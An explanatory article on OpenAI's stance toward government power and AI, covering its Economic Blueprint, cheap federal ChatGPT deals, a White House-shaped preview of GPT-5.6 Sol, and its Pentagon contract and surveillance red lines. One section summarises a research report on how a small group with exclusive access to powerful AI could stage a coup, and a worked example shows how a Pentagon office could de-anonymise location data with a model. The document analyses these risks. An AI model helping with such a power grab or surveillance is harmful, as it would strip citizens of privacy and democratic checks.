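# OpenAI on Working with Governments and Preventing State Abuse of AI

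## What has OpenAI said about AI and government power?

OpenAI is the American company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and has since restructured as a business, in which Microsoft holds 27% of the stock, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI says that democratic governments should adopt its AI quickly and that no government should use AI to amass power over its own citizens. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Chris Lehane, the vice president for global affairs, have put their names to most of the texts that state this position.

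State abuse of AI means a government using AI to spy on or coerce its own people, entrench itself in power over them, or coerce other states. In an executive power grab, a head of government or a small group around one escapes the checks of the legislature, courts, elections or officials. *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), a post on a company blog that gives only its author's views, explains most clearly from inside OpenAI why AI might make such a grab easier. Dean Ball writes that rulers have always needed soldiers, police, civil servants and taxpayers to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. Autonomous weapons could replace the soldiers, software could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could produce the revenue that once came from taxing people's work. The state would then no longer have to bargain with its population, even if elections continued.

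In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it gains over artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The clause about power exempts nobody, so it would cover a ministry, a president or OpenAI itself. But OpenAI did not define "unduly" or name anyone outside the company to judge what qualifies.

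### The 2024 op-ed

In a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024, "Who will control the future of AI?", Altman described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build a global AI that spreads the technology's benefits. In the other, nations or movements that do not share their values use AI to cement and expand their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. If authoritarian regimes took the lead, he expected them to hoard the scientific, medical and educational gains, force American and other companies to share user data, and then find new ways to spy on their citizens or build cyberweapons to use against other countries.

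Altman asked the United States to get four things right:

1. **Security.** AI companies should protect their data centres, their training data and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, with the government's help.
2. **Infrastructure.** Policymakers should work with industry to build far more data centres and power plants, and should invest in training people.
3. **Export and investment policy.** Washington should settle which chips, data and code may sit in data centres abroad, and should use its lead to draw more countries into an American-led coalition.
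4. **International norms.** Altman offered several models: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes; ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names; and a network of national AI safety institutes. He wanted China in the conversation.

Every abuser in Altman's op-ed is foreign or authoritarian. The word "movements" could include a domestic threat, but he gives no example of one. He proposes no check on the US government, such as limits on how its agencies use AI or oversight by Congress or the courts. He comes closest with an investment fund for countries that commit to "democratic AI protocols", but that condition would apply to the countries drawing from the fund.

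Altman's two futures cover every possibility only if the leading country stays democratic. A democracy could win the race and its government could then turn the technology on its own people. In Altman's defence, citizens of a democracy have courts, newspapers and a vote, while citizens of China have much less recourse, which is a good reason to prefer an American lead. But the American checks may not hold by themselves, especially if AI weakens them in the way Ball describes. Altman treated who governs as a separate question, telling Axios that OpenAI would proudly work with whoever became the next president.

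The first objections had little to do with state abuse. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed an advocacy group for mandatory AI safety rules, called the op-ed's safety component "vaporware" in the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed*. He agreed with Altman on cybersecurity and export controls, but objected that Altman sought investments that would help his own business, called for no immediate regulation, and made vague suggestions about an international body in the distant future. He is right about the op-ed's text, since none of its four steps would impose a safety rule on OpenAI.

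Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, saw the op-ed as a bid for OpenAI to become a national champion, a company that a government supports because it ties national strength to that company's success. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, he said that every emerging technology sector claims to be essential to American power and asks for subsidies on that basis. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but this motive could explain why the op-ed doesn't discuss the possibility that the government will misuse what it gets. A company asking the government to be its partner and protector has little reason to raise it. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'*, pointed out that the op-ed also appeared only weeks after OpenAI had put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board's safety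 committee.

### The Economic Blueprint

OpenAI (2025) supplied the missing principle six months later in its Economic Blueprint, released on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The full document, *AI in America*, uses "democratic AI" to mean AI that reflects values the United States has always stood for. It lists three such values: a free market; freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, so long as they follow common-sense standards; and preventing governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", or to threaten or coerce other states.

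The wording is a real improvement on the op-ed because it applies to the United States too. An American agency that used AI to control Americans would violate it as plainly as a Chinese one would.

OpenAI uses this principle to argue that the federal government should remove obstacles to frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). It introduces this argument with "To us, this means", immediately after listing the three values. It draws a comparison with the early car industry, for which it says the federal government removed a tangle of state rules.

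None of the Blueprint's proposals would put the principle against state abuse into practice. Much of the document concerns investment and infrastructure, including faster permits in "AI Economic Zones", federal commitments to buy the output of new infrastructure, a compact among allies on capital and supply chains, and computing power for public universities. It also proposes public protections, including measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material, labels that show where images and audio come from, and controls over how AI tools use personal data. These controls would restrict companies. OpenAI also wants to limit exports of frontier models to adversary nations that may misuse them, and to create safeguards against "state-sponsored misuse", which it lists next to crime and terrorism. Neither proposal covers US agencies acting inside the United States.

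Some of the other proposals would give the government more AI without setting rules for how agencies may use it. OpenAI asks Washington to help the public sector adopt AI tools "quickly and securely", and to encourage companies to support government agencies. It suggests that AI companies form a consortium to work with the national security community, partly to improve the government's access to advanced capabilities. The fifteen-page document contains no proposal for a warrant requirement, a public register of government uses, an outside audit or a ban on any particular use. The update that OpenAI announced in February 2025 added proposals on workforce training.

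The Blueprint recommended policies to lawmakers but did not ask for a law limiting surveillance, though an economic policy paper is perhaps an odd place to look for one. OpenAI later wrote limits of this kind into its agreement with the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense), which has three "red lines", including one on mass domestic surveillance. Those limits are terms between a supplier and a customer, rather than law.

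### Federal testing in exchange for relief from state law

Under the Blueprint's most contested proposal, companies that develop large language models could volunteer to work with the federal government, which would help define evaluations, test models and share classified intelligence about threats. In return, the companies would receive preemption from state laws on the types of risk that the national security agencies would handle, meaning that federal law would override those state laws.

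OpenAI gave details of the scheme on 13 March 2025, in its submission to the White House for a national AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025) proposed that the Commerce Department oversee the scheme, perhaps through a redesigned US AI Safety Institute, and give companies a single "front door" to the government. Participating companies would find it easier to win government contracts, including national security work, and would get liability protection. Lehane complained that 781 AI-related bills were already before state legislatures that year. He cited California's SB 1047, a frontier model safety bill, as an example of what preemption should cover, and acknowledged in a footnote that only Congress could grant preemption.

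OpenAI argues that a company cannot sensibly follow fifty different sets of rules on biological weapons or cyberattacks, and that only the federal government has the classified intelligence needed to test for such dangers. Both points have merit, but the same executive branch would then test the models, buy them and have the power to exempt their developers from other regulation. Overriding state safety laws would remove regulators who don't answer to the president and leave the companies more dependent on those who do. It would not directly free a federal agency to spy on anyone, because those laws mostly bind developers.

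David Robusto of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) saw the Blueprint as a retreat from oversight. In ARI's *Star-Spangled AI*, he wrote that two years earlier OpenAI had stressed the risks of frontier models and the need for government supervision. Now, he said, it used the language of the right to reject that supervision, conceding very little and asking for "total preemption" of state safety rules. "Total preemption" slightly overstates the request, which OpenAI limited to risks that federal agencies would handle, though a law like SB 1047 addresses those same risks. Robusto also supported the Blueprint's proposals for action on child abuse material and faster permits, and he called closer ties between AI developers and the national security community among its least controversial suggestions.

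The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was harsher in *On the OpenAI Economic Blueprint*. He quoted OpenAI's chief information security officer, who had promoted the blueprint by calling AI "the ultimate race", whose winner decides whether the future is free or repressed. Mowshowitz called this jingoism. He described the preemption offer as a fully optional safe harbour that companies could use to fend off every other requirement and ignore when it was inconvenient. But he agreed with most of the concrete requests, especially on electricity.

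He complained that the race crowds out safety. His complaint also bears on state abuse, although he did not apply it there. If losing to China means the end of freedom, any restriction on the American government's own use of AI starts to look like a handicap, and it becomes very hard to say when the emergency is over.

### OpenAI's best answer

The March 2025 submission repeats the Blueprint's three values almost word for word and gives OpenAI's best reply to the charge that it worries only about foreign governments. It argues that democratic AI starts with the US government, which should set an example of how a state uses AI to keep its people "safe, prosperous, and free", as OpenAI (2025) put it in a summary published the same day. China is moving towards ambitious targets for AI in its administration, security services and military. If democracies hold back, the only working model of a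 state that uses AI will be an authoritarian one.

This argument has some merit. Other governments do copy tools and habits, and refusing to use AI doesn't protect anyone from abuses by a state that is willing to use it. Some government uses of AI, such as helping a tax office answer letters promptly, also don't lead towards tyranny.

Unlike the Blueprint, the submission also proposes a way to link a country's access to American AI technology to how its government treats its people. Lehane proposed sorting countries into three tiers. Countries that commit to democratic AI principles, by using AI in ways that give their citizens more freedom, could enter Tier I and get the easiest access. China and a small group of countries aligned with it would form Tier III and get no access to democratic AI systems. Security rules for data centres in Tier I could forbid using them for the military or intelligence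 missions of Tier III states or of "human rights violators".

But the details weaken it. Tier I includes American allies because they are allies, along with countries that earn a place through their commitments. Tier II is only for countries with a record of letting restricted chips or other American technology leak to Tier III. A friendly government that spied on its dissidents but prevented such leaks would therefore have no obvious reason to fear demotion. Washington would also write the democratic principles and grade other countries on them, with no one assessing its own compliance.

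The chapter on adoption doesn't explain what a good example would look like. Lehane called AI use in federal agencies "unacceptably low" and asked for faster security approval, which then took 12 to 18 months, and for temporary waivers so that agencies could experiment with real data. He also proposed custom models for work such as geospatial intelligence, which would be trained on classified data and run on the government's own premises. These measures would speed up adoption, and OpenAI has since built a business around government adoption called OpenAI for Government. But a good example needs a standard that the government could fail to meet, and the chapter doesn't set one. It doesn't say which uses would make people less free or who would stop them.

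### Concentrated power in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI's leaders wrote much more about concentrated power, but they usually meant power held by companies. In *Our principles*, published on 26 April, Altman (2026) put "democratization" first among five principles and promised to resist the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few". He wrote that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not just by AI labs. He contrasted a bad future, in which a handful of companies control superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), with a good one, in which power is decentralised among people. The Decoder, a technology news site, pointed out that Altman did not offer competing providers as an alternative, so OpenAI could remain the central supplier and still present itself as a force for decentralisation.

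Deferring to democratic processes also has a drawback that Altman did not discuss. It addresses the worry that an unelected company will make society's choices, but it helps against an executive power grab only while those processes work, because a government that no longer answers to its legislature and courts will still describe its orders as the will of the people.

In *Built for broad benefit*, published on 8 June, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), did include governments when they opposed power "concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". Their main remedy was wide access. They argued that no one can dominate if everyone has capable AI. They also wanted an international organisation that could, among other things, slow frontier development when safety required it.

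Wide access is a serious idea that links OpenAI's commercial interest to its stated politics. People with strong AI tools can check official claims, organise and defend themselves in court. But a chatbot subscription does not match a government's police, prisons and tax records. Ball, writing from inside the company, doubted that decentralisation was enough. He wanted power set against power, as in the US Constitution, and cited James Madison's warning that "parchment barriers", limits that exist only on paper, do not stop a determined ruler. The Blueprint's sentence on state abuse is also a limit that exists only on paper.

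The sharpest criticism on this point came from the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a right-leaning, free-market think tank in Washington, which responded in 2026 to a later OpenAI paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. CEI's *Welcome to the Machine* argues that OpenAI's focus on harms from private companies glosses over government as the more consequential AI actor, and that the entanglement of state and industry is the most imminent risk. OpenAI's paper does mention governments that use AI to undermine democracy, but CEI's objection is about proportion. The Blueprint and the March 2025 submission support this objection, since they contain dozens of requests for partnership with the government and no proposal to restrain it at home.

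Altman came nearer to CEI's concern on 23 August, in an interview with the podcaster David Senra. Wheatley's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) reports that he feared a few companies or people would end up controlling AI and everyone else would lose their say. He added that fear of runaway AI could bring this about, because frightened people offer to trade "a lot of liberty for safety". Wheatley took this as a criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of the rival company Anthropic, who wants governments to have the power to block dangerous models. The warning is fair, since an agency that decides which models may exist has a great deal of power. But it is awkward coming from Altman, who had endorsed an international body able to slow the whole field only two months before. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) had already described him as trying to occupy both sides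 of that summer's dispute over control of AI.

In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The essay looks at AI through commercial, national and human "lenses". It discusses concentration of power under the commercial lens, saying that competition between companies helps to prevent it. Under the national lens, Altman and Brockman write that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems, which they treat as vital to security.

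The two lenses are hard to reconcile. Competition between companies does little to restrain a government that can buy from all of them, and a state that regards the strongest AI as vital to its security will want it first and on its own terms. Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In his commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, the Canadian education researcher Downes (2026) called the essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

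That is too dismissive of a proposal meant as a starting point. Its weakness against state abuse is that the thresholds would govern how capable a model is, and a government can already read its citizens' messages with models far below any limit that OpenAI has in mind.

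## What does OpenAI give the US government, and does it strengthen the executive?

OpenAI mostly gives the US government the same ChatGPT that companies buy, at a much lower price. These deals help officials work faster, but Congress, the courts or a newspaper could also buy almost everything they give the executive branch. Early access to unreleased models is more worrying, because an executive order of June 2026 arranges it for executive agencies and gives Congress and the courts no part in it.

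### OpenAI for Government

OpenAI launched OpenAI for Government on 16 June 2025. The programme put one name on the company's existing work with the national laboratories, the Air Force Research Laboratory, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Treasury. In the launch post, OpenAI (2025) made four offers to federal, state and local governments:

- its most capable models in secure settings, through ChatGPT Enterprise and a government version called ChatGPT Gov
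- a limited supply of models built specially for national security work
- practical help with using the technology
- advance insight into coming products, so that officials can plan for them

Any large business would expect secure software and help with using it. The custom models and the advance insight are forms of privileged early access, meaning that a government gets access to models, versions or plans before the public does, or on terms the public cannot get. OpenAI did not say which officials would see its plans or how far ahead. Software companies often show big customers their plans, so this may be a routine courtesy, but it matters more when the next product might be able to break into well-defended computer networks.

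The programme's first contract was a pilot with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said the pilot would explore how AI could transform the Pentagon's "administrative operations". Its examples were health care for service members and their families, data on programmes and purchasing, and cyber defence. It also said that every use had to follow its usage policies.

The Pentagon described its purposes more broadly than OpenAI did. In July 2025 it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI. Douglas Matty, its chief digital and AI officer, said commercial AI would help with essential tasks in the Pentagon's "warfighting domain", intelligence work and business systems, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon*. Matty was talking about all four companies, so his statement doesn't show what OpenAI's models did. But OpenAI's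 post mentioned only help with clinics, purchasing and network security, not the Pentagon's plans to use AI for combat and intelligence. The wording of the contract, which later caused a dispute, matters more than either description.

### ChatGPT for a dollar per agency

The General Services Administration (GSA), the federal purchasing agency, runs OneGov, a programme of government-wide software deals. On 6 August 2025, the GSA and OpenAI announced that each participating agency could use ChatGPT Enterprise for a year for $1. The offer covered the whole executive branch workforce, according to OpenAI's *Providing ChatGPT to the entire U.S. federal workforce* (2025). It included training and 60 days of unlimited use of advanced models and features. The Blueprint had called for this kind of quick public-sector adoption.

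OpenAI also promised not to train its models on what federal staff typed or on the answers they received. This protects the government's information from reuse by OpenAI, but it doesn't protect citizens' information from the government.

The discount was enormous. The government had previously contracted to pay $191 a year for each user, according to the Washington Examiner's *GSA partners with OpenAI to give federal agencies access to ChatGPT*. As an illustration, suppose that 2 million staff each had a licence at $15 a month, the standard fee that OpenAI quoted in 2026:

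2,000,000 × $15 × 12 = $360 million a year

This was not the 2025 price, though the older rate of $191 gives a similar total of $382 million. Neither total measures what OpenAI gave up, because many agencies would have bought far fewer licences at full price, and some would have bought none.

The $1 deal ended on 30 September 2026. Its successor, which GSA and OpenAI announced on 10 September, runs from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI set out the terms in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026): no licence fee, 50% off usage and no minimum commitment. The deal includes GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model. More than a million government employees already had ChatGPT through earlier agreements, and the new one makes about 23 million eligible.

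### Savings and dependence

A supplier that charges almost nothing for a year and then bills by use has an obvious commercial motive, because by then staff have learned the tool, managers have built it into their procedures, and leaving is expensive even though the contract allows it. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that by October 2026 agencies were struggling with their dependence on promotional prices. Paying by use also makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson cited a warning from Tracy Woo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, that a small group of heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost.

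But agencies can choose among several suppliers. Anthropic offered them 40% off usage in October, and Google was charging 47 cents per agency under a deal due to expire in mid-November. Microsoft had offered its Copilot chatbot free for a year, according to *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the price war. GSA credits its AI agreements with saving about $1.4 billion and bringing AI tools to roughly 3.5 million federal employees. The savings figure depends heavily on what agencies would otherwise have bought, but even a much smaller saving would be worth having.

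Buying AI from several competing companies stops any one of them from gaining power over the government. But it also makes state abuse of AI harder to prevent, because an agency refused by one company can take the same request to another.

The ordinary uses that OpenAI describes give little cause for concern. Georgia's Department of Revenue cut the time it needs to digitise a tax form from up to two weeks to 15 minutes. North Carolina's treasurer found millions of dollars in potential unclaimed property to return to residents. In a Pennsylvania pilot, state employees saved time on routine tasks, which OpenAI put at about 105 minutes a day in June 2025 and about 95 in August. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show what ChatGPT can do for a government but are weak evidence of the full range of uses.

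OpenAI must report usage and cost savings to GSA, with a progress check after one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *GSA OneGov Agreement With OpenAI* (2026), a blog post that summarises GSA's page on the deal. Those figures would help GSA negotiate, but they would not show whether an agency had used ChatGPT to answer benefit claims or to compile files on protesters.

Cheap office software could still strengthen the executive slowly, in the way Ball feared, if it let a government run its bureaucracy with fewer people who might refuse an order. ChatGPT Enterprise mostly helps officials who remain in their jobs, so an official still decides whether to send a letter that the chatbot drafts.

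### The GPT-5.6 Sol preview

In June 2026 the Trump administration influenced who could use an OpenAI model before its public release. The legal background was an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme within 60 days, which would work as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign communications, decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
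2. The developer gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a rejected draft from May would have allowed the government 90 days, and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The signed order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or clearance of new models.

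GPT-5.6 was ready before the scheme was. After the White House had previewed the model's abilities, two of its offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release to a small set of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that they asked because the model's abilities resembled those of Anthropic's Mythos, which had alarmed officials with its skill at finding software flaws. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

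OpenAI opened the preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, on 26 June. The Associated Press reported that about 20 customers had approval to use it and that OpenAI did not name them (ABC News, *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, 2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI wrote only that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, which is very different from letting officials choose the partners. The press accounts fit better with the original request and with an internal memo in which, according to Techopedia, OpenAI expected customer-by-customer approval.

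In the same post, OpenAI wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default" and complained that it kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. That is a fair complaint about delay, but OpenAI did not object to the White House helping to decide who gets a powerful technology first. Less than three weeks earlier, Altman and Pachocki had warned about power concentrated among governments.

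On paper, OpenAI was free to refuse Washington's request, but refusing would have been risky. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The text of the order supports this. But earlier in June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them days after their release. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also reportedly warned Altman against a public release without prior approval.

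The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the talks (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began.

Ordinary agencies got GPT-5.6 nearly four weeks after the public. On 4 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that the model had reached them through the version of ChatGPT Enterprise authorised by FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services. Early access had gone to a few offices near the top of the executive branch, so the $1 deal and the preview had almost opposite effects on who in government could use the newest AI.

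OpenAI itself slowed the release of its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the level of hacking ability that its safety rules class as "critical". A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Astra went first to organisations in Daybreak Access, OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders, on 3 September, with paying customers due to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI pulled the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* (2026).

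Governments kept some special access under this arrangement. In the September deal, OpenAI promised to approve every verified government entity for Daybreak Blue, its advanced access for cyber defenders, at half price. These entities may also request Daybreak Red, which covers exploit validation and simulated attacks. A county water utility could badly need such tools, but the promise also covers verified surveillance agencies.

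### How early access could help an executive power grab

The fullest argument that exclusive access is dangerous comes from *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They consider AI more capable than today's, and the part of their argument that concerns access runs roughly like this:

1. Seizing power normally takes many people's cooperation, as Ball also argued.
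2. Very capable AI could give a small group superhuman skill in planning, persuasion, weapons development and cyberattack, without recruiting those people.
3. If only a few senior officials or company executives can use that AI, their opponents have nothing comparable with which to detect or resist them.
4. The group can use its lead to gain more power, until it is strong enough to stage a coup.

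An executive might, for example, use an unreleased model to read opposition leaders' messages and find ways around a court order before the court's advisers knew the model existed. Davidson and colleagues add that the AI systems Ball imagined replacing soldiers and officials could be loyal only to the leaders. Their remedies include sharing the strongest systems with several independent parties, overseeing AI developers more closely, and buying AI for critical government systems from more than one supplier.

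GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't come close to meeting this argument's conditions. OpenAI judged it better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks, and thirteen days is a short lead. There is no evidence that officials used the preview for anything except assessment. But Astra reached OpenAI's critical level only two months later, and a month of exclusive access to a model like that would be much more useful to an attacker.

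The preview also let whoever chose the first 20 customers reward friendly companies and keep critics waiting, which requires no superhuman AI. Outsiders could not check the choices because OpenAI did not publish the names and the White House had not finished a standard for selecting them. The action against Anthropic's Fable shows why outside checks matter. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research behind that action and found no risks beyond those of other public models. Anthropic had already quarrelled with the administration over military uses of AI. This does not prove that officials acted out of spite, but without a published standard that is hard to rule out.

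### Why a government might need to see models first

If hospitals, banks and federal agencies learn that a model can find software flaws on the same day as criminals do, the criminals may attack before anyone has written a patch. Fortune (2026) described the limits on GPT-5.6 as an attempt to keep such abilities away from hostile states and other attackers. The June order sets up a clearinghouse to find flaws, rank them and distribute fixes, and this would work much better with a few weeks' notice.

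Governments can also test for things a company cannot, because they have classified knowledge of how real attackers operate. In one such test, CAISI found that a safeguard Anthropic had retrained for Fable 5 blocked the technique at issue in more than 99% of attempts. Fable 5 then returned to the market on 1 July.

Without outside testing, only the developer's leaders would know what an unreleased model can do. Davidson and colleagues worry about company executives as well as presidents, so keeping the government out of testing would not resolve their concerns.

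The case for testing is strong, but the order permits more than testing requires. A tester needs the model only long enough to measure it and report the dangers, and doesn't need to use it in live intelligence work or have a say in which businesses get it next. The order mentions requirements on "use" while the government has early access, but it lets the agencies and developers decide what those requirements are. If they limited access to testing and kept a record that outsiders could inspect, most of the danger of early access would go away.

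### Which branches get the tools

OpenAI's 2025 deal made ChatGPT nearly free only for the executive branch, the one part of the federal government that might try to escape the checks of the others. Congress and the courts could still have bought ChatGPT, but at ordinary prices.

Wider terms were possible, since six days later Anthropic offered its Claude models for $1 to all three branches, although GSA noted that Congress and the judiciary still had to approve the arrangement and buy through their own contracts. OpenAI's 2026 deal goes further by including legislative and judicial bodies along with states, localities and tribes. This is an improvement for anyone worried about an executive power grab, because congressional staff can use the same tools to search agency records, and a state suing the federal government can use them to prepare its case.

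Even at equal prices, use will be unequal because agencies pay for what they consume and the executive has by far the largest budget. The 2026 deal also does not change the June order's early access. A congressional committee investigating how officials were using an unreleased model would have only older models to work with.

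## Can OpenAI's terms stop a government from misusing its models?

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned weapons development and any "military and warfare" use. OpenAI then rewrote the policy and dropped that phrase without announcing the change, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. The new policy barred users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. A spokesperson said the new policy also ruled out communications surveillance, according to *OpenAI removes ban on military use of AI tools* (Robson, 2024).

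OpenAI said that a broad principle like "Don't harm others" was easier to apply. It also wanted to do some national security work, such as building cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. This is reasonable, since the old ban seemed to forbid even helping a military hospital with paperwork. But anyone could tell when a customer had broken it. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised flexibility and obeying the law, and that the law permits a good deal of weapons development and warfare.

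The $200 million pilot of 2025 had to follow the looser policy. In February 2026 OpenAI gave up more control when it agreed to offer ChatGPT on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted ChatGPT for "all lawful uses", which meant that OpenAI could not add its own restrictions. OpenAI had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this.

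### The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

The Pentagon also wanted to put AI from its four pilot companies on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to sign unless the contract banned domestic spying and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful purposes", which lets it use a model for anything legal, subject to stated exceptions. The administration accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

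On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to drop Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave the company six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's*. In March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", but a federal judge overturned the decision in August, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

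OpenAI reached and announced its own classified agreement on the day of Trump's order. In a 28 February post defending the deal, it said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms, and it opposed the designation of Anthropic.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can easily control what an AI company forbids. Even the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that strongly criticised OpenAI's deal, thinks companies shouldn't have so much power over the limits of people's privacy. But the argument depends on the law already covering what AI makes possible, and Anthropic disputed that it does.

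### The red lines and the contract

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists the company's three red lines and includes an excerpt from the contract. The excerpt allows use for all lawful purposes, with exceptions that are narrower than the red lines.

| Red line | Published clause | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information. 2 March: no intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, including with commercially bought data | Monitoring with some constraint (February); surveillance that the Pentagon considers unintentional (March) |
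| No directing autonomous weapons | The model may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | The model may not take over high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules | Decisions that no rule reserves for a human |

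The weapons clause also cites a Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing before anyone uses AI in autonomous systems. A testing rule makes little sense for something the contract forbids completely. The Pentagon writes its own directives, so it could relax the one the clause depends on.

OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, and that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself. Cloud-only access makes it hard to use the models in a drone that must fly without a connection, but a model in a data centre could still choose targets for people to approve. In *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, Laperruque (2026) warned of systems with a human in the loop "in name only" and cited Israel's Lavender system, whose operators spent less than a minute reviewing each target.

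The February text required intelligence work to comply with existing laws and orders, including the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches; the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA); and Executive Order 12333, a presidential order on intelligence gathering. Jake Laperruque, who works on surveillance at the Center for Democracy & Technology, pointed out that these laws and orders had not prevented mass surveillance before. The government collected Americans' phone records in bulk for a decade under a FISA provision.

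Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, concluded that the published terms gave OpenAI no free-standing right to forbid a lawful use. But in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she explained that the clauses had some value because repeating a legal duty in a contract can change the remedies. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could act on a breach of its own contract.

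### The March amendment

OpenAI had to revise the surveillance terms within days. Employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users moved to Anthropic's Claude, which became the most popular app in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder. Altman went to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to rework the contract. Altman admitted in a memo to staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed" and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

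OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the original wording had left "legitimate questions unanswered", especially about new ways AI could enable legal surveillance. He thought the new language addressed this, TechRadar reported. A Pentagon official told Axios that the change proved the dispute was "never about 'mass surveillance' in the first place". But that makes it harder to explain why the Pentagon broke with Anthropic.

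The new language was still unsigned when Axios saw it. In September, OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed agreement reflected all three red lines.

### A worked example

Suppose a Pentagon office that isn't part of an intelligence agency buys a year of phone location records for an American city from a data broker. The broker has replaced the phone owners' names with device numbers, so the office asks an OpenAI model to match each phone's overnight location to address records and produce a list of names.

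The February text would probably have allowed this:

1. The office needs a lawful purpose. The government treats such purchases as lawful, and no independent court has ruled on them, according to Laperruque.
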